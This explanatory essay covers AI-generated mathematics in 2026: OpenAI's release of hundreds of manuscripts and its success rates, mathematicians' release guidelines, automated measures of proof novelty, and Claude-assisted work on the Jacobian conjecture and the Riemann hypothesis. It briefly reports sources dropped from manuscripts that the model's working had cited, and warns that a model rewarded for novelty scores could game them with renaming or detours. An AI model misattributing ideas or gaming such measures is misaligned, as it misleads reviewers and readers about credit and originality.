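Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but the two numbers count slightly different things. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes the 372 as groups into which OpenAI organised its results, while the 4,000 are problems the company gave the model. A group may contain the answers to several related problems. Even so, giving both numbers is more informative than listing only the successes, and it partly answers Tao's complaint about a "sea of unreported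 failures".

The figure also depends on what counts as success. If 63% of the 372 are full solutions, that makes about 234, and the rate for full solutions alone falls to 5.9%. Including solutions of special cases raises it to about 8.4%. Solving a special case can be worth publishing, but it would not usually count as solving the problem. All these rates are calculated as if the unformalised proofs were correct.

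Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, at which the model would have solved about 1,800 of the 4,000 problems. The rate in this release could be lower, at 9.3%, because the problems were harder, because OpenAI applied a stricter standard to what it released, or both. Leech and colleagues describe these 4,000 as major open problems, whereas 9.3% would be unremarkable on a list of minor questions that few people had tried.

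The cost per result has a similar weakness, because the three-hour average covers only results that made it into the release. If the model spent three hours on every problem, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. At Leech and colleagues' cost estimate, that is roughly $1,000 to $11,000 per family. This is still cheap for a research paper, but it is ten times the figure that leaves out the failures.

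The rate also doesn't show how the model failed on the other 3,600 or so problems. It may have reported that it had no proof, or written a convincing but wrong one that OpenAI's checks caught. The difference matters to anyone who plans to use the model without those checks. Google DeepMind had published such a breakdown for Aletheia's attempts at the Erdős problems.

### What mathematicians have asked for

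Mathematicians had begun to write rules for AI-generated results before October. In June 2026 a group of them published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which grew out of a 2025 workshop in Leiden. It makes recommendations to individual mathematicians, institutions, governments and industry. The London Mathematical Society, in a notice with the same title, lists the reliability and attribution of automatically generated results among its concerns.

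The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, but support was not unanimous. The executive committee of the European Mathematical Society (2026) called the declaration's questions important and timely, and on 5 August it acknowledged a wide range of views, including among its members. Fields Institute's *Engaging with the Leiden Declaration* points out that the recommendations are general principles. They do not cover, for example, what a referee should do with a proof that no human author understands.

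More specific advice came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. OpenAI had approached some of its members about forming an external advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Ravi Vakil and Melanie Matchett Wood. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and, apart from confidentiality requirements, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public.

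AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a week before OpenAI's release. AGMAI first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use. The remaining recommendations are for companies that continue such tests anyway.

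AGMAI's new rules are for proofs that nobody yet understands. A mathematician who fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it should still follow the usual route of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. OpenAI says it drew on the new rules for the October release, but it followed some much more closely than others.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's release |
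|---|---|
| Do not test advanced problems on closed models | Used an unreleased model and defended the practice |
| Search the literature and cite the origin of each idea | Set up a protocol for citations and promised better ones in future |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives |
| Give the prompts, a summary of the working, the time and the cost for every result | Gave an average computing effort, with prompts and summaries for ten results |
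| Formalise proofs as far as possible and state what is missing | Released 300 Lean proofs, with more to follow |
| Report the failures and how the problems were chosen | Reported about 4,000 attempted problems |
| Fund human understanding through independent institutions | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

AGMAI recommends that a company cite the paper that first introduced an idea, even if the model found the idea independently. If OpenAI had followed this rule in August, the sphere-packing chapter would have cited Cohn and Miller from the start, whether or not the model remembered their work. Such a citation gives readers a better starting point for finding out where an idea came from, though it does not settle the question.

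Records of prompts and working would help establish things that can't be learned from a finished proof, such as how much direction people gave. The ten summaries cover under 3% of the 372 families, and Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling them "reasoning traces" because they are compressed accounts of the model's attempts. They may also be unusually tidy cases, unless OpenAI chose them at random.

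Two weeks after the release, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the libraries of formal mathematics. It also recommends that departments change how they review and hire people, because the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work is shifting quickly. Both recommendations are relevant to the October manuscripts. Checking and explaining somebody else's proof takes months, which is hard for a young mathematician to justify if only new theorems count towards a job.

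### Should OpenAI have released everything?

András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues for adding to public mathematical knowledge, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he admits he fears for his job, but he doesn't think anyone should keep problems unsolved "merely to protect a familiar way of working". Other mathematicians can't use a theorem that a company keeps to itself. By 10 October, other researchers were building on the zeta function result.

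Secrecy also harms people working on the same problems. Between 21 September and 6 October, mathematicians knew that OpenAI's model had settled more than 100 open problems, but not which ones. A doctoral student therefore could not tell whether their thesis question was still open. AGMAI objects to closed models, but says that companies with significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible.

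However, three hours of computing can produce a manuscript that takes a specialist weeks to check. According to Signal Desk, more than three dozen mathematicians described the release in terms such as "overwhelming" and "surreal", and the work of checking it falls largely on people outside OpenAI. AGMAI warns companies against using mathematical results as marketing while ignoring this burden. An unchecked theorem can also mislead people who build on it, as the two K3 manuscripts built on the eightfolds construction.

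These objections apply much more strongly to the 419 remaining manuscripts without a Lean proof than to the 300 results that have one. A specialist can start on any of the 300 by checking the definitions and the statement, while the others need somebody to referee the whole argument. OpenAI could have published the formalised results first and released the rest in smaller groups as specialists became available, starting with the theorems on which others depend. Mathematicians would have had fewer manuscripts to check at once, but the wrong sign, which was found less than a day after the manuscripts became public, might have gone undiscovered for longer.

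## Measuring how much of a proof is new

Nine mathematicians traced the sources of the unit distance proof by hand. Nobody has done this for most of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release, so researchers have looked for less laborious ways to tell how much of a proof is new. An AI system can read a proof and search the literature for its main ideas, or a program can compute a score from the results the proof uses.

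### What an AI reading of 38 families found

*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) surveys 38 of the 372 families in the release, selected for having the most prominent problems. An AI read each family separately, in four steps.

1. Read the manuscript, together with any Lean files and any summary of the model's working that OpenAI had released.
2. Pick out up to three devices on which the proof seems to depend, and trace each one through the argument.
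3. Search the literature for each device and its closest relatives.
4. Grade the device.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| New | The search found no precedent, even if the parts are classical |
| New combination | The ingredients are known, but putting them together or applying them here appears new |
| Incremental | The device refines or varies an established technique |
| Unclear | The evidence did not support any of the other grades |

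A rough count of the labels in the survey's tables gives 17 families with a new central device, 9 combinations, 11 that mix the two and 1 incremental result. Xie gives no totals because many labels are mixed. The count suggests the prominent proofs are more than combinations of known devices, but it depends entirely on how good the literature searches were.

Several of the proofs use an old theorem in an area where the search found no earlier use of it. Any continuous map from a finite-dimensional ball to itself leaves at least one point where it was, but this fails in infinitely many dimensions. Benyamini and Sternfeld showed in 1983 that a map of an infinite-dimensional ball to itself can move every point by at least a fixed distance, even if it never stretches distances by more than a fixed factor. An OpenAI manuscript uses such a map to prove that Thompson's group F, an infinite group,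 is not amenable, meaning that there is no consistent way to average over its elements. If there were, the map would have to leave some point almost unmoved, which contradicts the fixed minimum distance. In another manuscript, a 2009 theorem about computer circuits helps prove a statement about whether nearby numbers have an even or odd number of prime factors.

### A device graded new: the Unique Games gadget

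A unique game has a network of points and a fixed list of labels. Each link has a rule by which the label at either end determines the label at the other. With the labels 0 to 4, for example, the second label might have to be the first plus 2, counting round from 4 to 0. If some labelling obeys every rule, you can find it easily by trying each label at one point and following the links.

Under the Unique Games Conjecture, the problem becomes very hard if even a few rules have to be broken. If the conjecture is true, then with enough labels it is NP-hard to tell a network where some labelling obeys 99% of the rules from one where no labelling obeys more than 1%. An efficient method for telling them apart would then also solve a huge range of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable.

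OpenAI's proof turns logic puzzles into unique games. If the puzzle has a solution, some labelling must obey nearly all the rules, and if it has none, every labelling must do badly. It encodes answers as bit strings and tests whether they survive when noise changes some of the bits. The noise must rarely disturb an honest answer but must disturb every complicated linear pattern, so that anything else that passes the test is simple enough for a known theorem to handle.

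Noise can affect one rule for reading an answer from a set of bits much more than another. For example, the answer could be whether the number of 1s is odd, which is a linear rule, or which bit is in the majority, which is a nonlinear one. With 101 random bits, flipping one always changes the first answer but changes the second only about 8% of the time. The gadget in the proof is far more elaborate, but it also relies on a nonlinear rule whose answer the noise rarely changes.

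Xie says that Barak, Kothari and Steurer proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose in 2018 but could not fit them into the rest of an argument. OpenAI's proof keeps the simpler test and changes the noise. The search found no earlier gadget like it, and the grade "new" refers only to this gadget. Most of the surrounding proof comes from published work, including a theorem by Khot, Minzer and Safra that the argument uses unchanged.

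### A result graded as a combination: CM abelian varieties

The release also contains a proof of the Hodge conjecture for abelian varieties with complex multiplication (CM), which have unusually many symmetries. For instance, if you glue the opposite edges of a square to make a doughnut surface, turning the square by 90 degrees gives a symmetry that most such surfaces lack. The proof has to show that every class on these varieties that passes Hodge's test comes from smaller polynomial shapes.

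The manuscript first reduces all the classes to one standard relation, extending methods that go back to 2003. It then builds an object for which a certain integral is nonzero, keeping most of the ingredients fixed and changing one slightly. A small enough change keeps the integral nonzero, and because there are rational values arbitrarily close to any value, the new value can be a rational one with the arithmetic properties the proof needs.

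The AI reading found no precedent for this step, but the rest of the construction extends published work, and the overall grade was "combination". The manuscript has no Lean proof, and several of its formulas need consistent sign conventions, the kind of detail that went wrong in the withdrawn Hodge papers. The manuscript does not cite the withdrawn paper on eightfolds.

The two proofs have different grades, although each contains an apparently new step within a large body of known mathematics. A proof's grade depends on how much weight the reader gives to that one step, so descriptions of the steps are more informative than the grades.

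### Sources that appear in the working but not in the paper

The survey found several close precedents that the manuscripts do not cite. One manuscript, about charged particles moving at nearly the speed of light, controls their speed by bounding the total push on a particle over a short time instead of the force at each moment. Cheverry and Ibrahim had used this idea in 2025. OpenAI's summary of the model's working cites them six times, but the manuscript never mentions them. The summary for a result about disordered magnets also names two earlier papers that the manuscript omits.

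For the sphere-packing proof, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the model had information about Cohn and Miller's paper. These summaries are much better evidence because they show that the source was known and that the citation disappeared before publication.

The survey has serious limits. An AI made the judgements, and nobody has validated them independently. Xie defines "new" as new relative to the literature examined, and for some entries in the second group the AI relied partly on recall, without a fresh search. A later review corrected theorem statements but did not repeat every search. Since a missed source makes a device look new, further checking is more likely to lower the count of new devices than to raise it, just as Google DeepMind's count of new Erdős solutions fell when specialists examined them. The survey also favoured famous problems, so it is weak evidence about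 the other 334 families.

Reuse is better evidence that a device has value of its own. One manuscript proves a lower limit on the size of circuits with three layers, and Xie reports applying a lemma from it to circuits with any fixed number of layers. The proof of this extension is due to appear in a separate paper.

### Counting the results that two proofs share

Programs can compare proofs without reading them for ideas. Most of the methods below start from the list of results that a Lean proof uses, which Lean can supply automatically. The simplest comparison is the Jaccard distance. If A and B are the sets of results used in two proofs, the distance is

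d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

where the top of the fraction counts the results in both sets and the bottom counts those in at least one. The distance is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common.

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses three main facts: each prime in a list divides the product of the list, every number above 1 has a prime factor, and a number that divides two others divides their difference. The proof for primes of the form 4k + 3 uses these three facts and two more: an odd number leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and a product of numbers with remainder 1 also has remainder 1. The proofs share three of the five facts, so the distance between them is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

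Choosing 4P − 1 instead of P + 1 was the only new step in the worked example, but it does not affect this distance because it is a choice of number, not a result that the proof cites.

### AViD: a verdict on novelty

*Beyond Correctness* presents AViD, a system that uses a language model to translate a paper's theorems into Lean and then returns one of eight verdicts.

1. AViD tries six of Lean's automatic tactics on the statement. If one of them proves it within 10 to 30 seconds, the verdict is "trivial".
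2. It searches Mathlib for the theorem. If the theorem is there, AViD compares the two proofs, and a Jaccard distance above 0.5 counts as a new proof of a known result.
3. If Mathlib does not have the theorem, AViD searches two indexes of published statements, with 9.2 million and 8.07 million entries. It discards anything known to be later than the paper, and a language model judges whether a match is really the same theorem.
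4. If nothing matches, the verdict is that the statement is new.

On a small sample, the triviality test gave the expected answer for all 22 theorems that had a clear one, and two more were ambiguous. There is much less evidence for the distance measure. It agreed with the author's own labels on five pairs of proofs, but only two of those pairs help to show where the cut-off should be. Two proofs that √2 is irrational, one using divisibility by primes and the other counting powers of 2, shared 5 of 18 premises, so their distance was 1 − 5/18 = 0.72. This supports a cut-off somewhere below 0.72, but not 0.5 in particular.

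The other informative pair exposed a problem with Lean libraries. Euclid and Euler proved in very different ways that there are infinitely many primes, but the Lean versions of both proofs cited Mathlib's existing theorem. The measure therefore compared two short citations instead of the original arguments. The Lean versions shared one premise out of two, which gave a distance of 0.5.

AViD was also meant to detect papers that their authors had withdrawn because the results were already known. The study that came closest to testing this used five such papers and five comparable ones, and produced Lean statements for seven of the ten. The author judged all four statements from the withdrawn papers faithful, but none of the three from the other papers. The test therefore cannot show how often AViD would wrongly call a new theorem old. The test also used only the statements, so AViD never compared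 the proofs. Older duplicates are hard to find because many predate online preprints and are missing from the indexes.

### Proof distance: 19 ways to compare two arguments

*How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares 19 measures of the difference between proofs, using five proofs that there are infinitely many primes. One of the best was a Jaccard distance that counts everything a proof depends on, directly or indirectly, down to the foundations. The table gives similarity (1 minus this distance) and the result of running each proof as a program that takes a list of primes and returns a prime that is not on the list.

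| Proof | Main idea | Similarity to Euclid's proof | Missing prime for the list 2, 3, 5, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid's, rewritten as a lemma and a corollary | Multiply the primes and add 1 | 1.00 | 211 |
| Goldbach's | The numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on share no factors | 0.43 | 17 |
| Furstenberg's | Treat arithmetic progressions as the open sets of a topology | 0.33 | 211 |

The similarity scores rank the proofs as most mathematicians would expect, with Furstenberg's furthest from Euclid's. But when run as programs, Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs return the same prime for each of the 1,024 lists that Nikolaou tried. For the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, Furstenberg's topological proof produces the same number as Euclid's, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 211. The agreement depends on a natural choice about how to turn one lemma into a program, and disappears under another choice. Still, two proofs can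 use very different results and compute almost the same thing.

Nikolaou repeated the comparison in Lean with 19 proofs of three theorems. The average similarity was 1.00 for rewritten versions of the same argument, 0.66 for similar arguments and 0.45 for very different ones. This confirms that the measure works on ordinary Lean files, but Nikolaou chose the labels "similar" and "different". A survey for mathematicians to rate the pairs is ready, but the study includes no ratings.

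Some individual scores were clearly wrong. Mathlib's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses almost the same idea as Euclid's, with n! + 1 as the new number. Yet a Lean proof that cited it scored only 0.66 for similarity to Euclid's, while Goldbach's proof scored 0.88. Another proof used the fact that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … over all primes grows without limit, which immediately implies that there are infinitely many. But Mathlib's proof of that fact depends, nine links down, on the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. None of the measures separated out this dependence, which matters to any claim that the proof is independent.

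The measures also work best on two proofs of the same theorem, but the most interesting AI proofs are of theorems with no earlier proof. In the Lean tests, proofs of the same theorem averaged a similarity of 0.58, and proofs of different theorems averaged 0.50. Most of what the proofs share is basic library material. A researcher would learn very little from such a small gap about whether a new theorem follows from an old trick. Nikolaou suggests looking for the largest template that fits both proofs, but has not tested this.

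### AI proofs of Euclid's *Elements*

In the experiment on Euclid's *Elements*, Li and colleagues used the same formula to look for an AI style of proving, comparing the definitions, axioms and propositions that each proof cited. Proofs from three runs of Claude Opus 4.6 had an average similarity of about 0.68 with one another, but only 0.37 with the human proofs. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra showed the same general pattern.

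Proposition 5.18 is an extreme case because its human and AI proofs have no citation in common. The proposition is that if two pairs of quantities have the same ratio, the ratios stay equal when you add the second quantity of each pair to the first. For example, 1 is to 2 as 3 is to 6, so 3 is to 2 as 9 is to 6. The human proof is by contradiction and uses three earlier propositions. The AI proof uses the definition of equal ratios directly.

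Low similarity usually came from differences in citation rather than a new argument. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed the human argument but cited premises at a different level of detail, often by naming axioms that the human text leaves implicit. Yet the average distance from the human proofs was 0.63, which a cut-off of 0.5 would treat as structurally different. This is why AViD needs to remove some of the most basic premises before it compares proofs.

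Even when Opus took a different route from the human proof, about 47% of the citations that appeared only in the AI proof were to material the human proof depended on indirectly. The models often re-derived results that a human author would have cited. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer later, established propositions made almost no difference.

These results are good evidence that the models have stable habits, but weaker evidence that the habits are peculiar to AI. The 0.68 figure comes from comparing a model with itself, and the only human text used is Heath's translation of Euclid. Nobody measured how closely two human mathematicians would agree if they each wrote their own proofs of all 465 propositions.

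### PriorProof: surprise at the time of writing

A proof can also be compared with what its author would have been expected to use. Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, scores a Lean proof against an earlier version of Mathlib. The program finds the 32 earlier theorems whose statements are most similar and looks at which groups of related results their proofs used. It combines this with usage in the same part of the library and in Mathlib as a whole, which gives each group a probability q. The score is

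S = Σ wᵢ × (−log qᵢ),

where the sum runs over the groups that the new proof actually used and wᵢ is the weight of each group.

Suppose a proof uses two groups, with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/16 and weights of 1. With logarithms to base 2, they contribute 1 and 4 bits, so the score is 5. If both probabilities were 1/4, the score would be 2 + 2 = 4. The score is higher when a proof uses something that similar theorems rarely needed. Because the program uses only the earlier library, a method that later became standard still counts as surprising at the time it appeared.

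Somani tested the score on 76 pairs of proofs from Mathlib's topology section. Three mathematicians each chose the proof in each pair that took the less standard route. The score matched the majority's choice on 53 pairs, or 70%, compared with about 50% for guessing. It matched on 11 of the 12 pairs that Somani had picked by hand as clear contrasts, and on 42 of the other 64, or 66%.

The best of four language-model set-ups, using models from the GPT-5 generation, agreed with the mathematicians on 60 of the 76 pairs. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the study provides no evidence that the score is more accurate than asking a language model. The score's main advantage is that a reader can see which results raised it. It was also more reliable when the two scores in a pair were far apart, agreeing with the mathematicians on 16 of the 19 pairs with the largest gaps and 12 of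 the 19 with the smallest. The test covered library proofs from early 2024, so it provides little evidence about long AI proofs of research problems.

### Proof Perplexity: how hard a step is to recover

Das and Banerjee score each step of a Lean proof by how easily it could be recovered from Mathlib and the steps before it. Each score combines two numbers that range from almost 0 to 1.

- The first is 1 − r/w, where w is the size of the step's original proof and r is the number of moves a prover needs to rebuild it. If the prover fails, r is set equal to w.
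- The second measures how typical the step's pattern of dependencies is of some area of Mathlib.

The recoverability α is the smaller of the two, with a minimum of 1/501, and the surprise of the step is −log α. Proof perplexity is

PP = exp(Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ),

where sᵢ is the surprise of each step and wᵢ its size. It ranges from 1 to 501. If every step had a recoverability of 1/10, for instance, the perplexity would be 10.

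Das and Banerjee applied the measure to Claude's proof that at least two-thirds of the important zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. The proof scored 388 out of 501, and they conclude that it is not a simple recombination of known results. The individual scores do not support that strong a conclusion.

Anthropic's report presents one inequality in the proof as the new analytic ingredient, so a good measure should rank it near the top. The inequality's original proof has size 150 and takes 13 moves to rebuild, which gives 1 − 13/150 = 0.91. Its pattern is unusual for Mathlib, with a typicality of 0.048, so its surprise is −log 0.048 = 3.04. But 1,992 of the 2,399 steps have the maximum surprise of 6.22. One of them, an inequality that von Neumann published in 1937, scored that high only because Mathlib did not yet contain it.

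The formula can even give the maximum score to a trivial step. If the original proof takes one move and the prover finds it at once, then r = w = 1 and 1 − r/w = 0, the same value as when the prover fails. One step with the maximum score has a size of only 8 and a completely typical pattern.

The average also weights large steps very heavily. One step has a size of about 3.1 billion, 48 times the next largest in the published tables, although the text gives the largest size as 68,703. That step has a very ordinary pattern but the maximum surprise, so it may account for much of the total. Das and Banerjee also estimated the number of moves from the finished Lean proof instead of running a prover on each step. They did not score a human proof for comparison or ask mathematicians to rate the steps, so the figure of 388 is not evidence that this proof is more original than any other.

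### Pointless surprises and ordinary lemmas

An improbable step can be pointless. If someone adds five irrelevant results to the proof about 4k + 3 primes, the proof shares three results out of ten with Euclid's, and the Jaccard distance rises from 0.4 to 0.7. A rare but useless detour also raises the PriorProof score. Somani assumes that proofs are reasonably direct. The program has a check for detours inside a proof, but it did not run on the real data because the necessary details were missing.

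A proof with a deep idea can also use only common lemmas. The measures record which results a proof uses, but a mathematician may do something new by choosing an unexpected number, introducing a definition or applying familiar results in an unexpected order. Somani acknowledges that PriorProof cannot detect new definitions or new connections between familiar tools. Because it misses new definitions, it could overlook much of what was new in the Unique Games gadget. The new connections it misses are the kind of recombination that might persuade a sceptic.

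Even when an original proof scores high, the score may come from its less original parts. The unit distance proof would probably score high on PriorProof if Mathlib contained the theory of infinite class field towers, because theorems about points in a plane rarely need that theory. But the tower was the least original part of the proof, and the newer steps use much more common tools. Gowers proposes measuring the length of the shortest hint an expert would need. This would give credit for choosing the right approach, but nobody can yet compute that length.

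Rewarding a model for a high score would make these weaknesses worse. Nikolaou warns that a measure sensitive to presentation would reward a model for renaming things, splitting lemmas or taking detours. He recommends reporting several kinds of difference together, because it is harder to make a proof look new in all of them. None of his 19 measures had all ten properties he wanted.

The scores are more useful for deciding what to read. A program can find the known proof closest to an AI proof and mark where they differ, so a specialist can start there. This would save time on the 300 October results with Lean proofs. The other manuscripts would first need a Lean version or a reliable list of the results they use. Such a list is hard to get from the text alone because citations are missing.

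## The Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge obtained two famous results with Claude in 2026. Automatic measures of novelty would be little help with either. The first, in July, is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which consists of a single formula and cites nothing. The second, in November, is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he released as 17 million lines of Lean.

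### What a constant Jacobian determinant means

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y), for example, takes (1, 3) to (10, 3). This map is easy to undo because it leaves the second number unchanged. You subtract the square of that number from the first and get back to (1, 3).

The Jacobian determinant at a point is the factor by which the map scales tiny regions near that point, with a minus sign if it also flips them over. In the plane, you multiply the rate at which the first output changes with x by the rate at which the second changes with y, then subtract the product of the rate at which the first changes with y and the rate at which the second changes with x. For this map that gives 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1 at every point, so the map bends the plane without changing any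 areas. The map from (x, y) to (x², y) has determinant 2x. It folds the plane along the line x = 0, where the determinant is zero, and takes (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both to (9, 0).

If the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is not zero at a point, you can undo the map nearby. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, you can undo the whole map with another polynomial map. The one-dimensional case is easy because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) traces the conjecture to Ludwig Kraus in 1884 and, in its current form, to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939. Stephen Smale included it in his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century.

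### Checking the counterexample by hand

On 20 July, Alpöge posted a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem. The map takes (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

- u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere. This is easy to see at the origin, because the map there is approximately (z, y, 2x), which swaps two coordinates and doubles one. For all other points, you have to expand the determinant and check that every term containing x, y or z cancels. That is tedious by hand but takes only a few lines of Mathematica, which Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* provides.

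But the map takes three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The outputs are then:

- u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- v = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

Three inputs lead to the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse and the conjecture is false. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of Alpöge's post. The same formula disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, since the extra coordinates can be left unchanged. The two-dimensional case was still open in July.

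### Why brute force was unlikely to find it

Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls the formula, presented without explanation, a "massive miracle". The map has degree seven, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree up to 18. A general polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all except the constant one must be zero, which gives 1,329 equations (Tao's post has 1,299, an arithmetic slip). The map consists of three polynomials with at most 120 coefficients each, so there are only 360 unknowns to satisfy these equations.

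There are too many possible maps to try one by one. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps, and Alpöge's has a coefficient of 12, so a search would have to cover a wider range to find it.

Many maps that are easy to undo, such as (x + y⁷, y, z), satisfy all 1,329 equations, so the number of equations does not prove that solutions are rare. It does suggest that a map that satisfies them and cannot be undone must have some hidden structure.

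### The structure behind the formula

Mathematicians soon found that structure, and Tao wrote an explanation on 21 July with help from an AI chatbot. The explanation starts with the product of a linear polynomial L and a quadratic polynomial Q, which is a cubic.

1. You can't undo this multiplication in general. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) could come from an L with root 1, 2 or 3, with the other two roots in Q. Three inputs give the same output.
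2. You can undo it locally. Suppose L has root 1 and Q has roots 2 and 3. After a small change, the cubic might have roots 1.01, 1.98 and 3.02, and you could still tell which one belonged to L. This works as long as L and Q have no root in common. Tao guarantees that with one extra equation, which also stops you from doubling L and halving Q.
3. The pairs that satisfy this equation form a four-dimensional space, which is one dimension too many. Tao therefore keeps only the pairs whose product has a particular coefficient equal to 1. With the right choice of coefficient, a polynomial change of variables turns what is left into ordinary three-dimensional space.
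4. In the new variables, multiplying L by Q is Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes.

The three points that the formula maps to the same point come from the cubic q(p − q/2)(p + q/2), taking each of its factors in turn as L. Tao can verify step 3 but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Polynomial multiplication and the extra equation are both classical, but the slice that makes step 3 work looks new.

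### Recall, reasoning or search

Recall is an unlikely explanation, because mathematicians knew of no counterexample. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after the announcement, what most mathematicians had believed beforehand. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. Cook doesn't name the model, so it may not have been Fable 5, but the reply is what you would expect if the training data contained no counterexample.

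Besides recalling known results or reasoning, a system can search, which means generating candidates and testing them without any argument for why one should work. Search suits counterexamples because each candidate can be tested quickly. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University took a similar view, saying the result mostly showed that there are "a lot of polynomials".

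Tao's count is evidence against a blind search through coefficients, because there are too many polynomials to try. The model could still have run a guided search, picking a promising family of maps, such as those built by multiplying polynomials, and trying its members. Most of the difficulty would then be in picking the family, and that choice is hard to distinguish from reasoning. The formula shows reasoning in the product sense, because a valid calculation leads to a conclusion nobody had reached before, but the calculation is so short that it reveals very little about the process Fable used to find the formula.

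Mathew said the counterexample gave the "how" without the "why", and that it would be nice to have a story to tell. Tao's explanation provided most of that story within about a day of the announcement.

### The race for elliptic curves of high rank

AI did less well in another search where candidates are quick to test. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rational points are the solutions where x and y are whole numbers or fractions. On y² = x³ − 2, one such point is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent at that point meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000), and repeating this kind of construction produces infinitely many more rational points. This curve has rank 1, because one starting point is enough to reach all the others. A curve of rank 10 needs ten starting points, none of which you can reach from the rest.

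Most elliptic curves have rank 0 or 1, so mathematicians compete to find the exceptions. On 19 November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported on a race to find curves of high rank under a headline about "AI's current limits". Given a curve and a list of points on it, a computer can quickly confirm that the rank is at least the number claimed, so an easy test is not enough to make a search easy for AI. One possible difference from the Jacobian counterexample is that a single idea leads to the counterexample and its coefficients are tiny, whereas curves of very high rank tend to have coefficients dozens of digits long.

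### What the Riemann hypothesis says about primes

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the next day. Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that if all the important zeros have real part 1/2, this gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is about 130 too high. The Riemann hypothesis guarantees that this error is less than 550, and for larger numbers the limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

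OpenAI's October manuscript had excluded zeros with a real part above 7/8. That still allows an error of around 10²¹ in the estimated number of primes up to 10²⁴, ignoring smaller factors. The Riemann hypothesis lowers that limit to around 10¹².

Alpöge's release also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used in the same way to study primes that leave a given remainder on division, such as those of the form 4k + 3. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a website that maps the code, notes that the theorems do not cover two wider families, Dedekind zeta functions and automorphic L-functions.

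### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas the Riemann proof took weeks of exchanges between Claude and Alpöge, a specialist who had planned to work on the problem since he was a student. The timeline in his announcement begins on 6 October, and Quanta Magazine reports that he had the result by 16 November.

The strategy comes from Sergei Stepanov's proof of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis that concerns the number of solutions of an equation modulo a prime. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has every solution as a repeated root. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if each solution is a root ten times over, there can be at most ten solutions.

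Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated root. You detect repeated roots by differentiating, and Alpöge compares the difficulty to "differentiating whole numbers". He had noticed that two ideas, one of them new, worked together in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude towards a corresponding setting for the primes. There they replaced repeated roots with theta lifts, an established way of turning one automorphic form (a highly symmetric function) into another. Each lift in a chain represents one more repetition.

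Claude suggested that the chain should have about √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expects this detail to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He writes that by the end "Claude far outpaced me", and admits he has little mastery of the automorphic forms involved.

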